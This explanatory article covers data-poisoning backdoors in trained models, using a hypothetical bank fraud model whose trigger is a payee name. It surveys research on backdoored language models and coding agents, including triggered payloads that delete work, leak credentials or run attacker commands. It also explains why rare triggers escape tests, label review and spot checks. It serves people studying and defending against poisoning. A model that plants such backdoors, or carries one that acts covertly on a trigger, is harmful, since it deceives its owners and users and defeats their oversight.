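# Data-poisoning backdoors in pre-trained models, and why they are hard to detect

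## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a particular feature appears in the input. The model behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, deliberately altering the examples a model learns from. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, since the 2017 paper *BadNets*. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

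In an invented example, a bank uses a model to screen outgoing payments. The model labels each payment "fraud" or "legitimate" based on details such as the amount, the time, the sending account and the payee's name. The bank holds the payments labeled "fraud" and releases the rest. Someone has tampered with the training data so that the model labels any payment to a company called Quillmere Trading "legitimate". The model still catches false invoices and emptied accounts at its usual rate, but when a thief sends stolen money to Quillmere, the bank releases the payment.

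The model is a file of numbers called *weights*, plus a program that combines them with the fields of a payment record to produce an answer. A large language model has billions of weights. *Training* sets the weights automatically. A training program runs an old payment through the model, compares the output with the answer already recorded for that payment, and shifts each weight slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this for every payment in the collection, often several times. The recorded answer is called the *label*. Here it is "fraud" or "legitimate", and an investigator may have attached it months after the payment. The training program has no independent way to check the labels, so it adjusts the weights to fit a false label just as it would for a true one.

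Many organisations skip most of this work by starting from a *pre-trained model*, one that someone else has already trained. They either use it as it is or adapt it, usually by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The bank might buy a model that a vendor trained on payments from many institutions and fine-tune it on its own customers' records.

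The *trigger* is the input feature that activates the backdoor, here the name Quillmere Trading. The *payload* is the behaviour the trigger activates, here the answer "legitimate" for a payment the bank should have held. In a language model that operates a computer, the payload could be a command.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. If the bank tests its model on 100,000 old payments, none of them to Quillmere, and the model gets 99,200 right, clean accuracy is 99.2%. *Attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. An investigator who already knew about Quillmere could take 500 fraudulent payments, change the payee on each, and count how many now pass. If 480 do, the rate is 96%. The test has to use fraudulent payments, because an honest model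 would also pass the legitimate ones. Write *f* for the model, *x* for a payment without the trigger, *y* for its correct answer and *τ(x)* for the same payment redirected to Quillmere. Then:

- clean accuracy = Pr[ *f(x)* = *y* ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ *f(τ(x))* = "legitimate", given that *y* = "fraud" ]

The bank can measure clean accuracy at any time, but it can't measure the attack success rate without knowing *τ*, which the attacker keeps secret.

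*TrojAI*, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA on detecting backdoors in finished AI systems, adds to the definition that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. Otherwise it would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The trigger can still look ordinary, as a company name does in a payment record. In IARPA's example, a system classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing, but someone has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch, an everyday object in that setting, as a civilian.

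### How it differs from other attacks

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a piece of code. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious add-on for a programming tool that carried the name of Anthropic's coding agent and set up a lasting route for remote log-in. An analyst who takes such an add-on apart can in principle find the instructions that create the backdoor. The Quillmere rule has no such instructions. The bank runs the same program with or without the rule, and only the numbers in the weights file differ, so a scan for malicious code will not find it.

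Data poisoning is only one way to put such a rule into the weights. Someone who has the model file can change the weights directly, as in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), where the backdoor comes from editing a few of a network's internal units.

Most data poisoning does not produce a backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) surveys many attacks that aim only to make a model worse. One targets SpamBayes, an e-mail filter that learns from labelled messages. An attacker who gets words from legitimate mail into training messages labelled as spam can raise the spam score of legitimate mail. The victim can notice this attack because wanted messages start to disappear. Similarly, a bank whose fraud model was poisoned in this way would see more false alarms.

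The survey also describes poisoning with a narrow target, such as an attack that makes a speech recogniser mishear one person's pronunciation of one digit. This is closer to the payee case, and it differs only slightly from a backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker has to do anything after training. The speech attack needs no further action, because the target will speak the digit anyway. A backdoor works only when somebody presents the trigger to the finished model. For the bank, this means that a person must send money to Quillmere, and that payment leaves a record even if the model passes it.

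A third kind of attack, called evasion, leaves training alone. The attacker looks for an input that an honestly trained model happens to get wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) studies evasion in banking, with models that read a customer's sequence of card purchases. The attacker can usually only add new transactions at the end of the sequence, because past purchases can't be changed. In the more realistic version, they also cannot see the bank's model and have to practise on a substitute that they trained on different data. The attacker behind Quillmere doesn't need to search for an error left by honest training, because they put the payee rule into the model deliberately.

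Language models are also exposed to a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads while it works. If the bank used a language model to review payments, a fraudster might write "this transfer has already been approved" in the reference field and hope that the model accepted it as true. This attack would depend on the meaning of the words and leave the model's weights unchanged. A backdoor trigger can sit in the same field and look similar from outside, but its effect comes from training. A model without the backdoor would treat "Quillmere Trading" as an ordinary name, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has nothing to detect in it.

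*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard American vocabulary, which distinguishes most of these. According to the summary in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive AI, and adds others for generative AI, including supply-chain attacks and prompt injection. The bank's model is predictive, but that does not reduce its exposure to a supply chain.

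### Who has the access

A bank that trains its own model may still get its data from a vendor and its labels from an outside team. A person in either place can alter records or labels without touching the model. In other fields, far more people can tamper with the data. Goldblum and colleagues point out that builders of large datasets routinely collect material from anonymous sources on the web, so an outsider can leave corrupted data online for an automated collector to pick up, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users. *Malice in Agentland*, a paper presented in May 2026 on AI agents (models that browse the web or use software tools), describes an even less direct method, in which an attacker poisons the environment where an agent's training data arises instead of the data itself.

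A bank may instead hire a contractor to train a model on the bank's records. The bank can't directly see the training, so the contractor, or one of its employees, could add poisoned examples. The model can therefore be poisoned even if the bank's own records are clean.

The other two routes run through public model libraries, websites where anyone can download pre-trained weights and almost anyone can upload them. An attacker can train a model from scratch and upload it, or fine-tune a well-regarded model and republish it with a claim that it has been improved. An honest vendor can also pass on a backdoor unknowingly by building on a model that already contains one. *Malice in Agentland* treats backdoored base models as a separate threat from poisoned fine-tuning data, and IARPA warns that a trojan could persist when someone adapts a published model to a new use. Confirming that a vendor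 is trustworthy therefore doesn't establish that its model is free of backdoors.

What the bank can still inspect depends on the route:

| Who planted the rule | Training data | Training process | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier or labeller | Yes, the whole set | Yes, the bank runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor who trains the model | Only what the bank handed over | Only through the contractor's own records | If the contract includes delivery | Yes |
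| Uploader to a public library | Seldom more than a description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who fine-tunes and republishes | Seldom, for the added data | No | Yes, and often the original model's too | Yes |

If the bank only sends its payments to a vendor's online service and gets answers back, it has only the model's outputs, so the first three columns are empty no matter who the attacker was.

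The table matters because detection methods differ in what they need to examine. Goldblum and colleagues divide them into those that identify corrupted training examples and those that flag a corrupted model after training. Only a bank in the top row can use the first kind on the complete data, and even that bank may find the data too large to check. IARPA calls today's vast, crowdsourced public datasets impractical to secure or monitor, and its programme focuses on users who must judge a finished system. A buyer in the bottom row has one advantage if the original model is available and trustworthy, because it can serve as a *reference model*, a trusted version to compare with the suspect one. The two will always differ, though, since honest fine-tuning also changes the weights.

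The routes also suit different attacks. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, stress that an attacker who publishes a model cannot control who downloads it or what software it will run in. Publishing is therefore a poor choice for somebody who wants one particular bank to approve payments to one particular company. A labeller or contractor who knows where the model is going is much better placed to do that. A public upload makes more sense when many potential victims would be equally useful, such as programmers who run downloaded models on their own machines.

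### Evidence from coding agents, and from finance

A coding agent is a language model that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, often with little supervision. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) came from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It reported that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution. This means that an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer, which is among the worst outcomes in software security.

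Syros and colleagues, a team from Northeastern University and Microsoft that includes three people who worked on that report, published measurements the same month. They planted backdoors in two downloadable models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, with payloads that deleted the user's work, leaked information or gave an outsider access to the machine. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%, and the payload almost never appeared without the trigger.

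They also write that the backdoored models can beat the clean ones on standard tests of usefulness, which would give people a reason to choose them. The figures support this only partly. On one of two coding benchmarks, the smaller backdoored model averaged 35.6% against 31.0% for its clean counterpart, but on the other it scored slightly lower, at 40.9% against 42.9%. The larger backdoored model scored lower than its clean counterpart on both, with 36.5% against 40.9% and 47.3% against 54.3%, although it moved ahead on the first benchmark when the researchers left out runs that hit the time limit. A buyer who had the clean model's scores might have noticed that the larger backdoored model did worse, but might not have taken a gap of a few points as a sign of tampering, since fine-tuning can lower a model's scores for innocent reasons.

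In these laboratory experiments, the attackers controlled both the data and the training. The researchers found coding agents harder to backdoor than ordinary chat models, though they expect this to become easier. The supply chain is already a concern because people swap downloaded models in and out of agents that can act on their machines, and Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

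There is less evidence for payments. The closest research, *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), planted backdoors in models of financial transaction sequences. The trigger was a particular short run of transactions, and the payload was an outcome the attacker chose. The attack worked on several open datasets and types of model, and some poisoned models resembled the clean original so closely that the substitution would be hard to detect. The payee example is therefore technically plausible, but the experiments used public research data and did not involve a bank.

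None of these works describes the poisoning of a payment or fraud model in actual use, and the Quillmere case is hypothetical. Goldblum and colleagues list real incidents of other kinds, including the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and of commercial spam filters. They also cite a survey in which industry practitioners feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning, though this is evidence of concern rather than of actual attacks. The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because a working backdoor of this kind produces no visible fault until someone uses it, and a bank that discovered one would have little reason to announce it.

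## How do altered labels make a model depend on one feature?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The loss is commonly computed as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose the bank's model gives a payment a 0.9 probability of fraud. If the label is "fraud", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the label is "legitimate", which the model gave a probability of only 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.

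Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that, with the usual loss functions, the examples a model predicts badly have the most influence on the next update. False labels can therefore have a large effect on training. When a payment looks like fraud but is labelled "legitimate", the training program treats the model's answer of "fraud" as a large error, even though that answer may well be right.

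### A backdoor worked out by hand

A simple example is a logistic model that detects payment fraud. It adds up the evidence in a payment to get a score *s*, then converts the score into a probability of fraud, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The score is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which is a score of about 2.2. Suppose a model trained on unaltered labels gives a payment a score of 2.2 because the payee is new, the amount is unusual and the customer has never sent money at that hour.

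Now give the model one more weight, *v*, which it adds to the score only when the payee is Quillmere Trading. Let *q* be 1 for a payment to Quillmere and 0 for any other, and let *y* be 1 for the label "fraud" and 0 for "legitimate". Then:

- score = *s* + *vq*
- slope of the loss as *v* changes = (*p* − *y*) × *q*

The training program changes *v* in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the training data contain suspicious payments to Quillmere that somebody has labelled "legitimate". At the start, *v* is 0 and the model gives each of these payments a 0.9 probability of fraud, so the slope is (0.9 − 0) × 1 = 0.9. Because the slope is positive, each of these records pushes *v* down. For a payment to anyone else, *q* is 0, so the slope is 0 whatever the label, and the payment does not change *v*.

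As *v* falls, the model's answer gets closer to the false label and the push weakens:

| Weight *v* | Log-odds of fraud | Probability of fraud | Push from each altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| −2.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −4.4 | −2.2 | 10% | 0.10 |
| −7 | −4.8 | 0.8% | 0.008 |

If each push moves *v* by a tenth of its force, the probability of fraud falls to 50% after about 30 pushes, 10% after about 130, and 0.8% after nearly 1,300. A small set of altered records can supply this many pushes over several passes through the data.

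The rule also lets the thief's payments pass when they look quite unlike the altered records that created it. With *v* at −7, the other evidence in a payment to Quillmere would have to add up to a score of 7, which on its own means a 99.9% probability of fraud, before the model rated the payment even 50% likely to be fraudulent.

Payments to other companies can't create or undo this rule, however many there are. Only fraudulent payments to Quillmere with true labels could undo it. With *v* at −7, each such record would push the weight back up with a gradient of magnitude 0.992. But the bank's unpoisoned data may contain no such payments, and a few would not be enough. If 49 suspicious payments to Quillmere carry the false label and one carries a true label of "fraud", the loss is lowest when the model gives them all a 2% probability of fraud, and the bank still releases the money.

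### Why the rule stays conditional

The altered records also have unusual amounts and odd hours, so training on their false labels tends to lower the weights that link those features to fraud. If those weights fell too far, the model would start to miss ordinary fraud and the bank would notice.

The weights for the suspicious features hardly move, because correctly labelled payments hold them in place. Suppose 50 altered records share their suspicious features with 5,000 correctly labelled frauds. As soon as the weight for an odd hour begins to fall, the 5,000 frauds push it back up. Nothing pushes *v*, the weight for the payee's name, back up, so it falls until the altered records fit their labels and have almost no further effect on any weight. If the payee's name were not an input to the model, the same 50 false labels would only lower its fraud estimate for payments of this kind by about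 one percentage point.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, saw this effect in a language model with four billion weights. They fine-tuned it many times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned conversations, and compared the runs in which the backdoor took hold. When at most half the examples were poisoned, 31 of 36 models produced the payload on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. When more than half were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and the others often misbehaved on ordinary requests. The clean examples had kept the bad behaviour tied to its trigger, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden depends on the owner's clean data.

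A real network has no weight set aside for the name Quillmere, so training has to build something that responds to it. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed the smallest model that can do this, a single artificial neuron whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. Their data form two clouds of points, one for each label. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud, shifts those points by a distance α in a trigger direction, and gives them the other label.

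They found that clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is 0.01% when π is 1%. The larger effect, proportional to π, raises the model's margin for one class and lowers it by the same amount for the other, so it cancels out in the overall accuracy.

They also showed how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer examples. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong (α grows as π^(−1/2)). If the model can adapt its features to the data, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong (α grows as π^(−1/4)). The researchers found the same gap in networks trained on three standard image collections. The ability to form new features makes neural networks useful, but it also makes backdoors easier to plant. The exact formulas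 depend on idealised data, so the exponents are better for comparing the two kinds of learning than for predicting how strong a trigger would need to be in a bank's model.

### Altered labels, correct labels and human review

The Quillmere attack relies on false labels, so an obvious safeguard is to have people check them. With pictures, this can work. Turner and his colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds and horses. They found that 75 images with the trigger and a false label, 0.15% of the collection, were enough for a very effective backdoor. But a person who looked at those images would see that most were mislabelled.

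It is hard to choose which images that person should inspect. In one test, the researchers put 100 poisoned images into the collection. They trained a separate model on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to compute the loss on every image in the full set. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The mismatch between an image and its false label gives the label its influence on training, and it also produces a high loss in a model that has not trained on that image.

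The same paper also tested whether an attacker needs false labels. In *label-consistent* poisoning (also called "clean-label"), the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the desired class, so every label is correct. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the images in a class, the simple version of this attack had a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The toy model shows why. If it gives an ordinary invoice from Quillmere a 2% probability of fraud, and the invoice is correctly labeled "legitimate", the invoice pushes *v* down with a force of 0.02, which is 45 times weaker than the push from an altered record. The model can already predict the label from the rest of the payment, so training on the invoice does little to make it rely on the name.

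The researchers got around this by making the images harder for a model to recognise while keeping the labelled object recognisable to people. The model then relied on the trigger, and 75 correctly labelled images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues concluded that human inspection might be inherently ineffective against such attacks. A ranking by loss may still bring one of these images to a reviewer, but the reviewer will approve it because the label matches the picture.

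Even altered labels are harder for a reviewer at the bank to spot. Anyone can see that a horse is not a bird, but a payment record does not show whether the payment was fraudulent. Many suspicious-looking payments are honest, so a "legitimate" label on an odd transfer to Quillmere does not look obviously wrong. To check it, the reviewer has to go back to the investigator's file or to the customer. If the attacker has used only payments that really were legitimate, the labels will match the files. Reviewing labels can therefore find false ones, with some work, but a full set of correct labels does not show that the data are safe.

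### Experiments on data like the bank's

Payment records are tables, with a row for each payment and a column for each detail. Most backdoor research has used images or text. Three groups of experiments come closer to the bank's case, and the results that matter most for it are these:

| Study | Data | Models | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, with unpoisoned models in brackets |
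|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiter and colleagues | 589,000 loan records | Three transformers | Up to 3% | Close to 100% | Almost unchanged (66–67%) |
| Tajalli and colleagues | 11,162 bank marketing records | Three neural networks, one tree model | 5% | 96.8–100% | 82.8–86.6% (81.8–87.0%) |
| Tajalli and colleagues | 284,807 card payments, making them look fraudulent | The same four | 1% | 99.7–99.99% | 99.93–99.96% (99.87–99.95%) |
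| *Hiding Backdoors* | Purchase histories of 3,890 bank clients | Four neural networks | 10% | Uneven, with some failures | Mostly similar (55–64%) |

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) mainly studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, in three versions built for tables. They used the loan records, data on forest cover, particle physics and astronomy, and a synthetic set. Changing a single value in each altered record, and the label to match, gave an attack success rate near 100% in almost every combination of model and dataset. On the forest data, one model needed only 37 altered rows. The main exception was a large model trained on the small astronomy set, which averaged 90% in experiments with a less conspicuous kind of trigger.

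The altered-label attacks also worked on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. Avoiding neural networks therefore would not protect the bank from a poisoned training set. This matters in finance because, as the researchers note, firms often prefer decision trees, whose decisions are easier to explain to regulators.

Correctly labelled poison worked better on these tables than the simple version did on images. It exceeded 90% attack success in most experiments, but it needed about twice as much poison as the altered-label attack on the loan and physics data, and about three times as much for one model on the forest data (121 rows against 37). It failed for the large model on the forest and astronomy sets. This pattern fits the toy calculation. Models trained without poison got only two-thirds of the loan records right, so many correctly labelled rows were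 still badly predicted and could push the model strongly toward using a new feature. They got at least 94% of the forest and astronomy records right, which left less error for the trigger to reduce. Pleiter and colleagues themselves attribute the failures partly to having few target-class rows to poison.

These triggers used numerical columns, but a payee's name is categorical. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) extended the attack to both kinds of column and tested it on five datasets. The closest to the Quillmere case is a set of bank marketing records with nine categorical and six numerical columns. With 5% of the training rows poisoned, the attack nearly always worked, and clean accuracy stayed within the range of the unpoisoned models. With 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded between 84.7% and 98.5% of the time for seven of the eight combinations of model and target answer. The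 paper lists 10% for the eighth, possibly a misprint, since the same combination reached 100% at every higher share of poisoned rows.

*CatBack* also includes the only one of these datasets about payment fraud. The paper reports an attack success rate of about 99.9% for making card payments look legitimate. But 99.8% of the payments in that dataset are already legitimate, and the paper counts every triggered payment classified as legitimate as a success, so a model with no backdoor would score about as well. The table above shows results for the opposite attack, in which the trigger makes payments look fraudulent. Those results are strong evidence of a backdoor, but a thief would want fraudulent payments to look legitimate. The dataset also has no categorical columns, so it contains nothing like a payee's name.

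In another test, the attackers prepared the poisoned data without knowing which model the victim would train, and the backdoor worked about as well. It also worked on a commercial Google service that builds models automatically. A data supplier, who seldom sees the bank's model, could therefore plant a rule in it.

A method's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another, though. In *CatBack*, Tajalli and colleagues ran the method from the earlier transformer study on census records with 2% of the data poisoned, and it succeeded between 2% and 19% of the time. On bank marketing records, it succeeded between 24% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. *CatBack* presents a rival method, but three of its authors also worked on the earlier study, so they had no obvious reason to run their own previous work badly.

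*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* reports the weakest results for an attacker who can only alter data. Its models used real purchase histories, which listed in order the types of shop where a bank's client had spent money. They predicted whether the client would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. When the researchers added trigger purchases to 10% of the histories and reversed the labels, success depended heavily on the dataset and the model. In some runs the backdoor did not work at all, most often with the transformer on the smallest dataset and with one other type of network on the two smaller datasets. The study's near-perfect results come from attacks that also changed the model's design, which a labeller could not do.

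The models trained without poisoned data were right for only 55% to 64% of clients, in datasets where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so unchanged clean accuracy is less informative here than it would be for a good fraud model. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) had already found the same unevenness with much better data. It compared three network designs and four kinds of trigger over 180 training runs. The attack success rate varied widely with both the design and the trigger, but the kind of trigger made very little difference to accuracy.

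Together, the experiments make it likely that someone who controls a few per cent of the bank's records could plant the Quillmere rule, but they do not show that any particular attempt would succeed. None of them used the name of one payee among many thousands.

### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Most of these studies describe the poison as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered and the percentage hardly did. The experiment, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, was the largest of its kind up to then. If the percentage were what mattered, owners of large datasets would be fairly safe, since an attacker who needed 1% of ten million payments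 would have to poison 100,000 records.

During *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Nobody attaches labels at this stage. The correct answer at each point is the text that comes next in the document, so anyone who writes a document also writes its labels. In one study, each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The payload was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

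The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per weight. The largest model therefore read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Each model's training text also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text as well. They repeated every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

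Researchers measured the backdoor by giving each model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and comparing the *perplexity* (a measure of unpredictability) of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

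With 250 poisoned documents, the effect was weaker in the smallest model. The charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show a final rise of about 240 for that model and between 400 and 520 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes are hard to tell apart. The timing supports the main finding more directly, because the backdoor appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, even when the amount of clean text in between was very different.

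Souly and colleagues then checked whether this depended on the gibberish payload or on pre-training. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, teaching it to switch from English to German at the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Next they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The result also held for a commercial OpenAI model, which they could fine-tune only through the company's public service.

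The toy model gives one reason to expect this. Each altered record pushes *v* once in every pass through the data, and the other payments never push it, so having ten million of them instead of ten thousand makes no difference. In a real network many features share the same weights, and clean data could gradually weaken the rule. The researchers suggest that larger models make up for this because they learn from fewer examples. Seddik and Seddik's theory explains only part of the result, because in their model a trigger of a given strength still needs a given share of the data. Feature learning weakens that dependence but does not remove it. With feature learning, cutting the share twentyfold requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times without it.

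### What a fixed number means for the defender

Under the older assumption, an attacker who needed 0.1% of the text would have had to supply about 7,000 documents of average length for the smallest model in the study and about 155,000 for the largest. If 250 documents are enough for both, a larger collection makes them easier to hide without adding to the attacker's work.

The same arithmetic weakens spot checks. Suppose 100 altered labels are enough to plant the Quillmere rule, and the bank examines 2,000 records chosen at random. The sample has about an 86% chance of including at least one altered record if the full set has 100,000 records, but only about a 2% chance if it has ten million. A quality guarantee has a similar weakness, since a supplier who promises that 99.9% of labels are correct could still deliver 10,000 false labels in a set of ten million. The bank also can't weaken the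 rule by buying more clean data, unless those data include correctly labelled frauds that contain the trigger.

However, the number 250 is not a safety threshold. Anthropic described the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes behaviours, and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful payloads. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The pre-training experiments also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product.

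A 2026 study by Pallakonda and colleagues supports the idea that a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned examples, but it found very different numbers. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. Their payload was more difficult than producing gibberish because the model had to carry out the user's request while also issuing a second command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data had no consistent relation to the outcome. However, they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, a much narrower test than the hundredfold range in the 2025 fine-tuning experiments.

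Near the threshold, chance had a large effect on whether the backdoor worked. Four runs with identical data but different random starting points ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final losses were almost the same, so an owner who watched the loss during training could not have told which run had produced the working backdoor.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 in one with 7 billion. The attack used adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a model instead of retraining all of it. The results suggest that larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, but the figure for the larger model comes from only three runs.

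Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both questions the 2025 study left open. They poisoned only the pre-training text, then used clean training to turn the models into agents that could run commands, and tested whether the trigger could still make an agent run the attacker's program. It could, but they used far more poison, about 100 million tokens, which was 0.1% of the text and some 240 times the amount in the earlier study's 250 documents. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the payload appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests in a model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. With the other kind, the largest model reached only 10.5%. When they cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, close to the amount in the 2025 study, the attack's success rate in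 the largest model stayed above zero, but Hu and colleagues do not claim that the attack is dependable at that level.

The experiment shows that larger models were easier to poison. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so it doesn't test whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. It also isn't fully independent of the 2025 study, because Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both.

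An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of texts planted on web pages would survive collection and filtering. To get 250 of them through, an attacker would have to plant text on between 100,000 and a million pages, which the paper still describes as feasible with automation. Anthropic defends publishing its results by arguing that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data rather than by the exact number of examples they could insert.

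That limit protects a bank much less. Someone who labels or supplies the bank's payment records does not have to get past a web filter, because their records go straight into the training set. They could add a few hundred false labels in a few weeks of ordinary work.

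## Why does the tampered model pass ordinary tests?

Before a bank uses a model, it usually tries the model on a *test set*, a collection of payments that the bank kept out of training and whose correct answers it knows. The simplest test set is a random sample of past payments. The share that the model gets right is an estimate of how often it will be right on similar payments.

In an average, each kind of payment counts only as much as its share of the traffic. Let ε be the share of payments that go to Quillmere, *B* the model's accuracy on those payments and *A* its accuracy on all the others. Then:

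- overall accuracy = (1 − ε)*A* + ε*B*

If one payment in a million goes to Quillmere, the model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.0001 percentage points of overall accuracy.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Suppose the test set has 100,000 payments. The chance that none of them goes to Quillmere is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90.5%, and in that case the test never triggers the rule.

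If the test does include one payment to Quillmere and the model misjudges it, measured accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points. Measured accuracy also varies with which payments happen to be sampled. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the typical size of this variation, called the *standard error*, is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100,000), or about 0.044 percentage points, which is 44 times the effect of the misjudged payment.

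Even these figures flatter the test, because passing an honest payment to Quillmere is correct and only a fraudulent one can expose the rule. If one in 100 of the company's payments is fraudulent, the chances look like this:

| Payments in the test | Chance of at least one to Quillmere | Chance of at least one fraudulent one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
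| 10,000,000 | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a rare case with frequency ε is missing from a test of *m* inputs but turns up among *N* inputs in use, roughly e^(−*m*ε) × (1 − e^(−*N*ε)). If a bank tests 100,000 payments and then handles ten million, the chance that Quillmere appears only in use is about 90%. The formula treats later payments as another random draw, which understates the bank's risk, because a thief who knows the trigger can send a payment to Quillmere at any time.

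Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. As a partial remedy, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave on each test query, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolate from the highest values to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

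That method extrapolates from near misses, and a well-confined backdoor may not produce any. In the logistic model of the previous section, the weight *v* affects a payment's score only when the company is Quillmere, so the scores of other payments can't reveal its effect. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* makes a similar point in its mathematics, where a rare group of inputs that the test missed adds a separate error to the forecast.

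### BadNets

The first well-known experiments on this used such an acceptance test. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outsider to train a network, and accepts it only if it reaches a chosen accuracy on images the customer has kept hidden from the outsider.

One set of networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The trigger was a small bright mark in the corner of the picture. In one version the payload raised each digit by one, so the network read a marked 7 as an 8. Another set of networks sorted American road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the payload was to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

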